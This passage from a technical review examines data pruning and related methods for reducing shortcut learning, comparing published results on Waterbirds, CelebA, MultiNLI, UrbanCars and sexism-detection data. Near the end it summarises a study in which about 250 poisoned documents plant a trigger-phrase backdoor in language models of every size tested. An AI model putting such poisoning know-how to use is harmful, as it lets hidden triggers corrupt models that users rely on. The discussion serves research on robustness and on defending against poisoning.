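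| DFR (balanced training data) | 90.2 | 97.0 | 71.5 | 82.5 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 92.4 | – | – |
| Pruning | 90.93 | 92.48 | 75.88 | 81.07 |

The table supports the claim that pruning is competitive with other methods that use the same labels, but not the paper's claim that its results are state of the art.

Pruning beats JTT and CnC, but here it uses group labels for the training data and they don't. The fair comparisons are with Group DRO, PDE and DFR on balanced training data. On Waterbirds, pruning's worst-group accuracy is 0.7 points higher than DFR's, with reported spreads of 0.6 points for pruning and 0.8 for DFR. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both, 0.7 points is about five of the 642 test images. But pruning's mean accuracy is 4.5 points lower, or about one extra error in every 22 typical images, so most practitioners would choose DFR on these figures.

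On MultiNLI, pruning clearly beats DFR, by 4.4 points, but Group DRO's WGA is 1.8 points higher than pruning's, and its mean is slightly higher. Pruning's results have a spread of 1.6 points, so this is only weak evidence that Group DRO is better.

The table also leaves out the strongest version of DFR, which uses held-out data. Mulchandani and Kim exclude it because it relies on an extra group-balanced set. The distinction is reasonable, but their own method assumes group labels in the validation set, and anyone with those labels could use them for DFR. Fazla and Hashemi list this version at 92.1% WGA and 96.7% mean accuracy on Waterbirds, both higher than pruning's results.

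Some of the figures for competing methods come from earlier papers, including all four for Group DRO. The Group DRO figures match the results that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with early stopping. Their paper also reports 91.4% WGA and 93.5% average accuracy on Waterbirds after a wider search over penalties, stopping times and group adjustments. With those figures in the table, Group DRO would be ahead of pruning on both datasets, though by only half a percentage point of WGA on Waterbirds. The wider search also takes more training runs, which the table does not show.

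ERM benefits from tuning too. When Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and selected the best by WGA on the validation set, plain ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds. Pruning gains 16 points over Mulchandani and Kim's baseline but would gain only about five over this one. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that higher learning rates made networks less reliant on shortcuts across many datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. A practitioner should try a few learning rates before crediting any method with a gain over ERM.

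### The label-free version has no measured rivals

Mulchandani and Kim report no results for JTT, CnC, DFR or Group DRO on the eyeglasses task or Hard ImageNet. They compare label-free pruning only with keeping all the data and with removing the easiest samples. They argue that methods that infer groups cannot work in these two settings. Their regularized network's failure on the eyeglasses task supports this for JTT and CnC, but measuring each method's accuracy would have been more convincing.

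Like two-stage selection, JTT might make a weak shortcut worse. Its error set would probably include hard-to-classify men with eyeglasses, so JTT would give extra weight to the images that pruning deletes. Nobody appears to have tested this, although the test needs only existing code and data.

Several methods that use training labels cannot run on the eyeglasses task because the training set contains no women with eyeglasses. Importance weighting would divide by zero, balanced subsampling would reduce every group to zero samples, and Group DRO would have no loss to measure for the missing group. DFR could still work if the practitioner collected held-out photographs of women with eyeglasses. Someone with group labels for the training set could more simply delete all the men with eyeglasses, since a classifier trained on photographs without eyeglasses was accurate on women who wore them.

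Pruning without labels therefore has a plausible use that the older methods don't cover. The evidence shows that it improves on ordinary training, but doesn't establish that it outperforms competing methods.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers test several of the older methods again, but neither includes Mulchandani and Kim's pruning. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) compare their label-free two-stage selection, keeping 10% of the data, with methods that use group labels. These are worst-group accuracies (%):

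| Method | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Group-balanced ERM | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 58.7 | 74.1 | 71.3 |
| DFR | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| CnC | 88.5 | 77.4 | – | – |
| JTT | 86.0 | 74.0 | – | – |
| Two-stage selection | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The Waterbirds and Colored MNIST figures for Group DRO, DFR, CnC and JTT again come from earlier papers, so small differences in those columns mean little.

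Group DRO is no longer an upper limit for methods without training labels. In 2021, Liu and colleagues treated it as an oracle, a method with extra information that others could approach but not beat. It now trails label-free selection on all four datasets, and simple group balancing beats it on three. On Colored MNIST, it is only two points above class-balanced ERM. Poor tuning could explain part of its weak performance, since Group DRO is sensitive to regularization.

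Group-balanced ERM deserves more attention than it usually gets. On Waterbirds, it reaches 90.0% WGA and 98.2% average accuracy. With the same kind of labels, Mulchandani and Kim's pruning reaches about one point more WGA but nearly six points less average accuracy. This comparison is rough because the two papers have different ERM baselines, but the difference in average accuracy is hard to attribute to the baselines, since Mulchandani and Kim's ERM model also averaged 98.1% and their pruning lowered it.

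Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, compare methods without group labels in either the training or the validation set. Every method except ERM uses half of the validation set for training. The other half is for choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. DFR normally balances groups, but here it has to use class labels instead.

Their own method looks for directions in a network's feature space that produce the same prediction for samples of different classes. A water background that makes the network answer "waterbird" for both kinds of bird would be an example. The method then retrains the last layer to minimize

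λ · L_samples / L_shortcuts

L_samples is the loss on the real samples, and L_shortcuts is the loss when the last layer sees only the shortcut directions. Minimizing L_samples / L_shortcuts keeps predictions accurate while making the shortcut directions useless for predicting the class. The results are worst-group accuracies (%), averaged over three runs. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of groups such as religions correlate with the label "toxic".

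| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair color) | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 40.6 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| DFR with class labels | 90.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 79.9 |

ShortcutProbe has the highest worst-group accuracy on every dataset. Its 11-point lead on CelebA is substantial, but its half-point lead over DFR on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between runs.

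A result on Waterbirds alone can overstate how well a method works without group labels. DFR reaches 90.3% there without them, but the validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, where the validation data has no such balance, DFR reaches only 72.2%. Jain and colleagues measured 88.4% for last-layer retraining on CelebA with validation group labels, although they used a different network.

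ShortcutProbe also depends on held-out data. When Zheng and colleagues ran it on the Waterbirds training set, it improved little on ERM, because the network misclassified too few of those images to reveal the shortcut. Pruning does not need held-out data, because it scores samples early in training.

JTT did worse than ERM on CelebA in this comparison, which fits the earlier finding by Idrissi and colleagues that JTT depends heavily on validation group labels. They repeated their own comparison on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead of WGA. The drop in average WGA over the four datasets ranged from 10 points for group-balanced subsampling to 24 points for class subsampling, and was 20 points for JTT.

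### Matching the method to the labels

The same experiments suggest labeling the validation set first when only some of the data can be given group labels. With group labels in the validation set only, the best method that Idrissi and colleagues tested, class-balanced weighting, averaged 76.2% WGA. Adding group labels for all the training data raised the best average to 80.5%, with Group DRO. That 4.3-point gain is less than half of the smallest loss from removing the validation labels. The validation set is also usually much smaller than the training set, so it needs fewer labels.

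These recommendations assume that the practitioner has checked whether the shortcut is weak or strong and is using a tuned ERM model as the baseline.

| Group labels available | Method to try first | Alternatives | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, weak shortcut | Prune the hardest samples of each class | Collect samples that contradict the shortcut | No measured comparison with rivals |
| None, strong shortcut | Two-stage selection | ShortcutProbe, if held-out data is available | Both may miss a shortcut that does not dominate the model's errors |
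| Validation only | DFR on held-out data | D3M, JTT, CnC | DFR needs enough validation samples from the smallest group |
| Training and validation | Group-balanced subsampling or weighting | Group DRO, PDE, DFR, pruning hard majority samples | Weighting and Group DRO need early stopping or a strong penalty |
| Training and validation, but one group has no training samples | Delete all samples with the spurious feature, if they are few | DFR on held-out data that includes the missing group | Weighting, subsampling and Group DRO cannot balance an empty group |

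## Checking a pruned dataset and recognizing failure

A pruned dataset can be less biased than the original and still produce a worse model, and the damage often doesn't show up in average accuracy. The broadest evidence comes from Dharmasiri and colleagues, who selected subsets of ten datasets with known spurious correlations (eight image and two text) and measured both the subsets and the models trained on them.

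### How well the scores find minority samples

Three of the five scores compared come from training a network on the data: EL2N, uncertainty (the entropy of the predicted probabilities) and forgetting (how often the network gets a sample right and later gets it wrong). The other two are distances in the feature space of a pretrained network, one to the nearest cluster center and the other to the center of the sample's class.

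If a score can find minority samples, pruning by that score can also delete them. The researchers measured how well a score finds these samples by its average precision. They went down the ranking from the highest score, calculated the minority's share of the samples so far each time they reached a minority sample, and averaged these shares. If a dataset has two minority samples and they rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 75%. A random ranking has an average precision of about the minority's share of the dataset.

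Forgetting had an average precision of 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking. The figures were 13.8% and 5.0% on UrbanCars-C, and 35.9% and 30.4% on MetaShift. Uncertainty and EL2N both did substantially better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison. Distance to the class center did no better than random on CivilComments, with 37.3% against 38.2%.

Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that the distance scores are less likely to worsen a bias by accident, but this doesn't hold in every case. Fine-tuning the network on CivilComments raised the 37.3% to 45.8%, and on MultiNLI and the CelebA hair-color task both types of score found minority samples about equally well. If a score can't identify minority samples, pruning with it can't protect them, and the subset keeps roughly the original skew.

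### Computing the bias level

The bias level, the highest ratio P(a | y) / P(a) in a dataset, is 3.67 for Waterbirds. The table shows how three hypothetical deletions would change it:

| Training set | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Background matches label | Bias level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,057 | 56 | 3,498 | 184 | 95.0% | 3.67 |
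| All minority images deleted | 1,057 | 0 | 3,498 | 0 | 100% | 4.31 |
| Half of each majority group deleted | 529 | 56 | 1,749 | 184 | 90.5% | 3.19 |
| Landbirds cut at random to 1,113 | 1,057 | 56 | 1,057 | 56 | 95.0% | 1.90 |

The last deletion cuts the bias level almost in half, although the background predicts the label as often as before. Only the class sizes have changed. Bias levels are therefore comparable only between datasets with the same class balance.

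With two classes of equal size, the bias level has a maximum of 2, which it reaches when one background occurs in only one class. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected nearly equal numbers from each class, and a random 10% of Waterbirds had a bias level of 1.87. Selecting by distance to the nearest cluster center gave levels from 1.89 to 2.00, depending on the selection rule. In a subset of about 480 images, a level of 2.00 means that one minority group has no images left, whereas random selection would leave about twelve. Dharmasiri and colleagues nevertheless describe these levels as similar.

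Selecting samples by EL2N score changed the level more. On 10% of UrbanCars-C, keeping the hardest samples gave a level of 1.54 and keeping the easiest gave 2.0, compared with 1.92 for random selection.

### Why a lower bias level does not guarantee robustness

Dharmasiri and colleagues tried five selection rules: keeping the highest scores, the lowest, those nearest the median, an even spread over 50 bins, or a random choice. They trained a model on each subset, with the same number of weight updates whatever its size. These are some of the worst-group accuracies (%), with average accuracy in brackets:

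| Dataset | Share kept | Random | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40% | 58.2 (96.6) | 74.6 (98.0) | 30.2 (95.2) |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 40.5 (95.3) | 68.5 (96.7) | 29.1 (95.1) |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 44.7 (95.3) | 31.9 (85.2) | 24.8 (94.8) |
| MetaShift | 40% | 73.8 (88.3) | 78.5 (90.6) | 58.6 (86.4) |
| MetaShift | 10% | 58.5 (88.4) | 11.4 (42.9) | 54.5 (84.7) |
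| CelebA (hair color) | 40% | 58.9 (93.4) | 38.3 (94.9) | 79.0 (88.0) |
| MultiNLI | 10% | 58.4 (73.6) | 7.7 (19.5) | 45.6 (70.6) |

Keeping the hardest samples consistently lowered the bias level but did not consistently raise worst-group accuracy. It beat random selection on five of the ten datasets with 60% of the data kept, on six at 40%, on six at 10% and on only two at 5%.

Average accuracy can stay high even when pruning lowers WGA. A model trained on the easiest 10% of Waterbirds averages 95.1%, about the same as one trained on a random 10%, but its WGA is only 29.1%. Random selection has a milder version of the same problem. As the share of Waterbirds kept falls from 60% to 10%, average accuracy drops only from 97.3% to 95.3%, while WGA drops from 67.3% to 40.5%.

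Models trained on small subsets of the hardest samples probably do badly for several reasons. Dharmasiri and colleagues cite earlier explanations that such subsets cover too little of the data and that models overfit to their peculiarities. Mislabeled samples and extreme outliers also rank as hard. The MultiNLI result fits the idea that many of the kept samples contradict the usual rule. With three classes of about equal size, guessing would get a third of the examples right, so a model with 19.5% accuracy must have learned something misleading.

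Two experiments suggest that difficulty matters separately from bias. The first fixed the number of samples from each group, which kept bias identical, and chose the hardest, the easiest or a random selection within each group. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, the hardest samples gave a comparable or lower WGA than the others. The second experiment discarded the samples with the top 3% of scores, then kept the hardest of the rest. This raised WGA where keeping the very hardest had failed badly, such as when training on 5% of Waterbirds. Keeping samples near the median also helped there, but on 10% of Waterbirds it gave a WGA of 47.2%, about 21 points below keeping the hardest.

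Their practical advice is to keep the hardest samples, and to keep enough of them that performance at least matches a random subset of the same size. Keeping the hardest samples suits datasets with strong shortcuts, and these benchmarks were chosen for theirs. Comparing against a random subset is a sensible test for any pruning method, but average accuracy alone is not enough. On CelebA, training on the hardest 40% gives average accuracy 1.5 points higher than training on a random 40%, but worst-group accuracy more than 20 points lower.

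### Damage to whole classes

Pruning can also ruin accuracy on entire classes, even in datasets with no known spurious feature. Vysogorets and colleagues tested established pruning scores on standard image datasets and measured accuracy on the worst class. One score, dynamic uncertainty, measures how much the predicted probability of the correct class varies during training. With one network on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, it arguably gave the best average accuracy of all the scores, but using it to prune the dataset to 10% of its size removed some classes completely.

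Their own method, DRoP, sets the share to keep of each class by how often a preliminary model misclassifies it:

dₖ = d · eₖ / ē

Here d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, eₖ is the error rate of class k on held-out data, and ē is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Suppose two classes have 5,000 images each, with error rates of 10% and 30%, and the practitioner wants to keep half the data. The average error is 20%, so DRoP keeps 25% of the first class and 75% of the second. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, DRoP keeps all of that class and distributes the excess among the other classes. It then chooses the images at random within each class.

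When Vysogorets and colleagues halved CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst class was 45.3%, compared with 35.8% for the full dataset and 30.1% for ordinary random pruning. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% on the full dataset to 63.7%. Choosing samples at random within classes also tended to work better than choosing them by score.

DRoP addresses differences between classes, not reliance on spurious features. If it keeps half the waterbirds at random, about 95% of those kept will still be on water. Vysogorets and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy in a side experiment on Waterbirds, but they apparently set a separate quota for each group, which requires group labels.

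### Five checks, in order

These results suggest the following sequence:

1. Train a comparison model on a random subset with the same number of samples from each class, using the same number of weight updates.
2. Repeat both runs with several random seeds.
3. Inspect the removed samples.
4. Measure accuracy on every class.
5. Test on a small set in which the suspected spurious feature is absent or swapped for the other class's.

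Matching the class counts in the first check prevents the pruning method from getting credit for a better class balance. If group labels are available, a random subset with balanced groups is a useful third comparison because it shows how much room for improvement remains. Dharmasiri and colleagues got a WGA of 88.6% with such a subset containing 10% of Waterbirds, 20 points above their best selection without group labels.

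Repeating the runs matters most for small subsets. When Fazla and Hashemi kept the hardest 10% of MetaShift by EL2N, WGA varied between seeds by 19.6 points around a mean of 35.2%. If the standard deviation between runs is s points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). With three runs each, that is about 2.4 points when s is 3, and 16 points when s is 19.6. The seeds should also change the scoring run and the random subset, since both affect which samples remain.

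Published comparisons cannot replace these runs. On UrbanCars-B, Dharmasiri and colleagues found that keeping the hardest 10% of samples by EL2N beat random selection by 12 points, while Fazla and Hashemi found that it lost to random selection by more than 22. Both groups used the same dataset, score and subset size, so details of training or scoring probably caused the difference.

In the third check, the practitioner first counts how many samples each class lost and, where group labels exist, how many each group lost. The practitioner then looks at a random selection of the removed samples for wrong labels, unusual but valid cases, and any feature that is more common among them than among the samples kept.

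Accuracy by class can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had 76.1% accuracy overall but only 48% on cartons. Many training photographs of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters, and none of the validation photographs did. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image raised carton accuracy by 40 points and lowered overall accuracy to 49.4%.

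The watermark experiment is an example of the fifth check. This check works best with two versions of the same image. For example, a practitioner can paste each bird onto both kinds of background and count how often the prediction changes. If none of 100 predictions changes, the true rate of change is probably below 3%, because a 3% rate would produce at least one change about 95% of the time.

Any edit can disturb a network, so the test needs a control. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a placebo edit of the same kind, such as replacing one lake with another. Only the amount by which the rate of changed predictions exceeds the placebo's rate counts as evidence of a shortcut. Edits can also damage the core feature. If a hand check finds that a share δ of the accepted edits did so, the rate of changed predictions on the valid edits is at most the observed rate divided by 1 − δ. For example,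 if the observed rate is 4% and δ is 10%, the rate on valid edits is at most about 4.4%.

### Deleted minorities and lost rare cases

If pruning has deleted a minority group, average accuracy stays close to that of the random subset, but accuracy on the swapped images drops sharply. If the class balance is unchanged, the bias level rises towards its maximum. This is the most likely failure when someone removes the hardest samples from a dataset with a strong shortcut. The remedy is to restore those samples and prune within the majority groups instead.

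Average accuracy can also hide the loss of rare cases, but some of the removed samples can be used to test for it. Suppose a practitioner trains one model without the hardest 10% of 10,000 images and another without a random 10%. About 100 images will be missing from both training sets. After correcting wrong labels, the practitioner can compare the two models on these images. If the first model does clearly worse, it has lost something that a random deletion of the same size preserves. Using three random subsets instead of one gives about 300 comparisons, though some images will appear more than once.

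### When one shortcut replaces another

Pruning can fail in another way when a dataset has several shortcuts, which Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study. Each image shows a car on a background with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. UrbanCars-B and UrbanCars-C each use one of the two features, and UrbanCars-A uses both.

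*GRIT* (2025) lists the training counts for each class of car: 3,610 images where the background and the object both match the class, 190 where only the background is unusual, 190 where only the object is, and 10 where both are. Suppose a practitioner knows about the background shortcut and randomly deletes images with the usual background until each class has 200 images with each kind of background. The background then carries no information about the label. But the object still matches the class in about 380 of the 400 images left in each class, or 95%, so it is as good a shortcut as before, and the model can no longer use the background instead.

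Li and colleagues found that methods designed to combat shortcuts often made models rely less on one of the two features but more on the other. They didn't test pruning by difficulty, so the size of the effect for such pruning is unknown.

Worst-group accuracy can miss a model's switch from one shortcut to another because it usually reflects only the images where both features are unusual. Li and colleagues therefore measure three gaps, one each for images with an unusual background, an unusual object, and both. Each gap is the average accuracy, weighted by the training frequencies, minus the accuracy on those images. If pruning reduces the background gap from 20 points to 5 but raises the object gap from 10 to 25, the model has probably replaced the background shortcut with the object shortcut.

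Alavi's analysis of a linear model shows that a gap can also widen when reliance on the remaining shortcut has not grown. The analysis concerns edits to training images, but the arithmetic applies to any method that removes one shortcut and leaves the model's other weights unchanged. In this invented example, the car contributes 1 to the score for the correct class, the background contributes 1.5 and the object 1.2. An unusual background or object subtracts its value, and the model is right when the total is positive:

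| Image | With both shortcuts | After removing the object shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Both features match | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Only the background is unusual | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Only the object is unusual | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Both are unusual | −1.7 | −0.5 |

Cars on unusual backgrounds now fail because the object had been compensating for the misleading background, which still contributes 1.5. Alavi calls this effect "loss of accidental support". The worst group has moved closer to the right answer, and Alavi proves that in this model WGA never falls as a method removes more shortcuts. A practitioner who looks only at WGA would therefore miss the new failure.

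To distinguish the two explanations, the practitioner can swap the backgrounds of the same test images and compare how much the output changes for the models trained before and after pruning. If it changes more after pruning, the model relies more on the background. If it changes by the same amount, pruning has probably removed something that offset the background's effect. In either case, the remaining shortcut needs treatment too.

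Results on UrbanCars-A show how hard this is without group labels. Across subsets of 5, 10, 40 and 60% of the data, the best WGA that Dharmasiri and colleagues report for selection by EL2N or cluster distance is 27.2%, with an average accuracy of 94.3%. A group-balanced subset of the same size reached a WGA of 64.8%. Small differences on this dataset mean little because each test group has only 125 images. At 60%, for example, the hardest samples beat a random subset by 0.8 points, or one image.

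Even a model that passes tests for both features may rely on a third. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that such tests confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcuts, not that it uses relevant features. A partial remedy is to test the model with the core feature covered, for instance by a gray rectangle of fixed size over every car. On a balanced set of 100 covered images, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of five points, so a result well above 60% means that the model can still predict the label from the surroundings. This does not by itself prove that a shortcut remains, because the model might ignore the surroundings when the car is visible, so a high score calls for further swap tests.

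## Pruning text data and fine-tuning sets

In text, a spurious feature can be a word, a phrase or the length of a sentence, and a dataset often contains several. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose such patterns for MultiNLI, written as short expressions that a program can check. They then edited examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they report. RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining, relied on six and did not rely on patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used.

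One of these cues is the word "never", which has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. If a third of the examples without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the examples with it are too. This correlation is much weaker than the one between background and bird in Waterbirds, yet Mulchandani and Kim needed only 100 hard examples with "never" to make BERT depend on the word.

Group labels are easier to get for text than for images, because a few lines of code can find every example with a negation word. Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns as groups for last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, retraining with these groups matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy from hand-labeled groups.

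Text classifiers also usually start from a pretrained model, which may already have learned an association that pruning the fine-tuning set cannot remove. In *Influence scores at scale for efficient language data sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) tested difficulty scores on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI. They noted that researchers had developed these scores mainly for images, and it was unclear how well the scores would work with pretrained language models.

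### AFLite: removing the easiest examples

An older method for text removes the easiest examples instead of the hardest. Sakaguchi and colleagues proposed AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a dataset of commonsense questions. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it in more detail. It works as follows:

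1. Train a network on a small part of the data, such as 10%, and set that part aside. Use the network to turn each remaining example into a list of features.
2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Repeat with many random splits. An example's predictability score is the share of its held-out predictions that are correct.
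4. Remove a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples, skipping any below a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until too few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

An example gets its score only from classifiers that did not train on it, so memorization cannot make it look easy.

On Waterbirds, a linear classifier could predict most labels from the background, so AFLite would remove mostly majority images and keep most of the birds on the wrong background. As the majority shrinks, the background predicts the label less well, so the scores fall and fewer images qualify for removal. This makes AFLite suitable for strong shortcuts. With a weak shortcut such as eyeglasses, it would remove the men with easily recognized faces and keep the hard cases that teach the shortcut.

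Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa on the result. They tested it on HANS, a dataset for detecting reliance on word overlap. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", although the words are the same. These are accuracies (%) on cases where the second sentence does not follow from the first:

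| What the sentences share | All data | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| A continuous string of words | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| A complete grammatical phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

On all three tests, training on the data AFLite kept gave higher accuracy than training on the full dataset, although the result on the last test varied by 15 points between seeds. Filtering made little difference on most of the other tests, and accuracy on questions about who did what to whom fell from 72.6% to 69.9%.

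AFLite does not distinguish shortcuts from easy core features, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove genuinely easy examples. When they filtered SNLI more strictly, human accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original data to 77.8% on the remaining examples. Filtering did more harm on ImageNet, where they kept 40% of the images and tested on unusual photographs. Their best network scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% after random removal and 20.6% with all the data.

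### Dataset cartography

A single difficulty score can confuse a wrong label with an example that the model is still learning. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, separated the two by recording the probability pₑ that the model gives the correct label after each of E epochs:

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

These invented examples show the three regions of the resulting map. The last column gives the two-class EL2N score after the first epoch:

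| pₑ over five epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn | 0.14 |
| 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | Ambiguous | 1.27 |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Hard to learn | 1.34 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the hard-to-learn region often contains labeling errors. An early EL2N score barely separates it from the ambiguous region.

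RoBERTa scored 87.6% on an independently collected dataset when trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, 87.2% with the hardest third, 86.6% with the third selected by AFLite and 83.9% with the easiest third. Training on all of WinoGrande gave 86.0%. Training failed on subsets that contained only the most ambiguous examples and made up less than a quarter of the data. Replacing a few of these examples with easy ones made training succeed but lowered accuracy on the independent dataset.

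These tests measure how well a model transfers to new data, not whether it relies on a particular shortcut. Keeping ambiguous examples could preserve a weak shortcut. If a model first misclassifies a hard example and later gets it right by using a spurious word, the probability it assigns to the correct label rises during training, so the example looks ambiguous.

### Sexism detection with EL2N and PVI

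Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues tested removing the hardest text examples in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*. Their training set has 9,541 short texts, of which 1,269 (13%) are sexist. It includes counterfactuals, which are existing texts minimally edited to change their label. These are meant to stop a model from treating words such as "women" as signs of sexism.

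Besides EL2N, they used pointwise V-information (PVI), which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta introduced in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). It measures how much the input helps a model predict the label:

PVI(x, y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y | ∅)

Here g′ is a model trained on the texts and their labels, and g is a model trained on the labels with empty inputs, so it can learn only how common each class is. If g gives "sexist" a probability of 0.13 and g′ raises it to 0.90 for a sexist text, the PVI is 2.8 bits. If g′ instead lowers it to 0.05, the PVI is −1.4, which means the text misled the model. A non-sexist text can score at most 0.2 bits, because g already gives its label a probability of 0.87. PVI scores are therefore comparable only within a class.

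EL2N scores also differed by class, averaging 0.79 for sexist texts and 0.13 for the others, and the researchers ranked the texts in each class separately. In their earlier study, *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024), pruning had worsened the class imbalance and, in the worst case, removed the hateful class entirely.

The next table shows macro-F1 for pruning by EL2N. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. EDOS and EXIST are independently collected sexism datasets.

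| Model and training data | Held-out data (13% sexist) | EDOS (24% sexist) | EXIST (48% sexist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all data | 73.4 | 53.4 | 40.5 |
| BERT, random 15% removed | 69.2 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| BERT, hardest 15% of each class removed | 78.4 | 60.9 | 51.6 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 82.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 |
| RoBERTa, hardest 15% of each class removed | 81.1 | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| RoBERTa, 15% removed, all hard non-sexist texts | 78.5 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

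BERT's gains on all three datasets were statistically significant. Pruning did not significantly improve either model on HateCheck, a set of handwritten test cases, and removing 60% of the data usually did worse than removing 15% or 30%.

The researchers conclude that EL2N works better than PVI, but the difference may be due to chance. Within one class of a two-class task, both scores depend only on the probability of the correct label, so they give the same ranking if they come from the same network. RoBERTa's results with the two scores were nearly identical.

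Pruning may also have helped by making the models label more texts "sexist". BERT trained on all the data scored only 40.5 on EXIST, where always answering "not sexist" would score about 34. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since removing only hard non-sexist texts changed RoBERTa's score more favorably where sexist texts were more common, by −3.5 points on the held-out data, −0.8 on EDOS and +16.0 on EXIST. Adjusting the unpruned model's decision threshold would test how much of the gain comes from this shift.

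Many of the hardest non-sexist texts were counterfactuals, such as "On the average, women are as intelligent as men". These texts contradict the shortcut from gendered words to "sexist", so the methods for strong shortcuts would keep them. The researchers argue that such minimally edited texts teach a model too little and that removing them separates the classes better. Removing them may help on ordinary social media posts, but a moderator would also need to know whether the pruned model now flags statements in favor of equality. Accuracy on pairs of original and edited sentences would show this, but the researchers report only overall scores for the held-out data.

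### Large language models and the 250-document result

The experiments on removing hard text examples used BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers, so they do not show whether the same pruning would weaken shortcuts in a large language model. A model that writes answers also needs a different difficulty score, because an answer has many tokens (words or parts of words) instead of one label. Averaging the loss over the tokens is one option, but this would rank answers full of rare names as hard even if they taught no shortcut. The sexism study cites projects that used a variant of EL2N to select fine-tuning data for larger models and PVI to filter data about users' preferences, but it describes their aims as general performance or efficiency.

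A poisoning experiment offers indirect evidence about how few documents can affect a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tested for a backdoor, an unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, which in this case was writing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with about 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

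When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, they also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. As with rare spurious features in images, keeping the percentage of poisoned examples tiny doesn't guarantee safety, and adding unrelated clean data may not reduce their effect.

Accidental shortcuts differ from an attacker's because nobody designs them to be learned. An attacker can pair a phrase with the same behavior every time, while a word like "never" also occurs in many examples with other labels, which push the model away from the shortcut. So 250 is not an estimate of how many ordinary documents create an accidental shortcut. The experiment also did not test whether hard documents have more influence than easy ones.

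### Changing how the model learns instead of the data

Pruning is no help when every fine-tuning example has the unwanted feature. In May 2026, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, proposed GRASP, a method that keeps all the data and restricts what the model can learn from it. It works with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small update ΔW for each of many weight matrices:

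1. Fine-tune the model normally.
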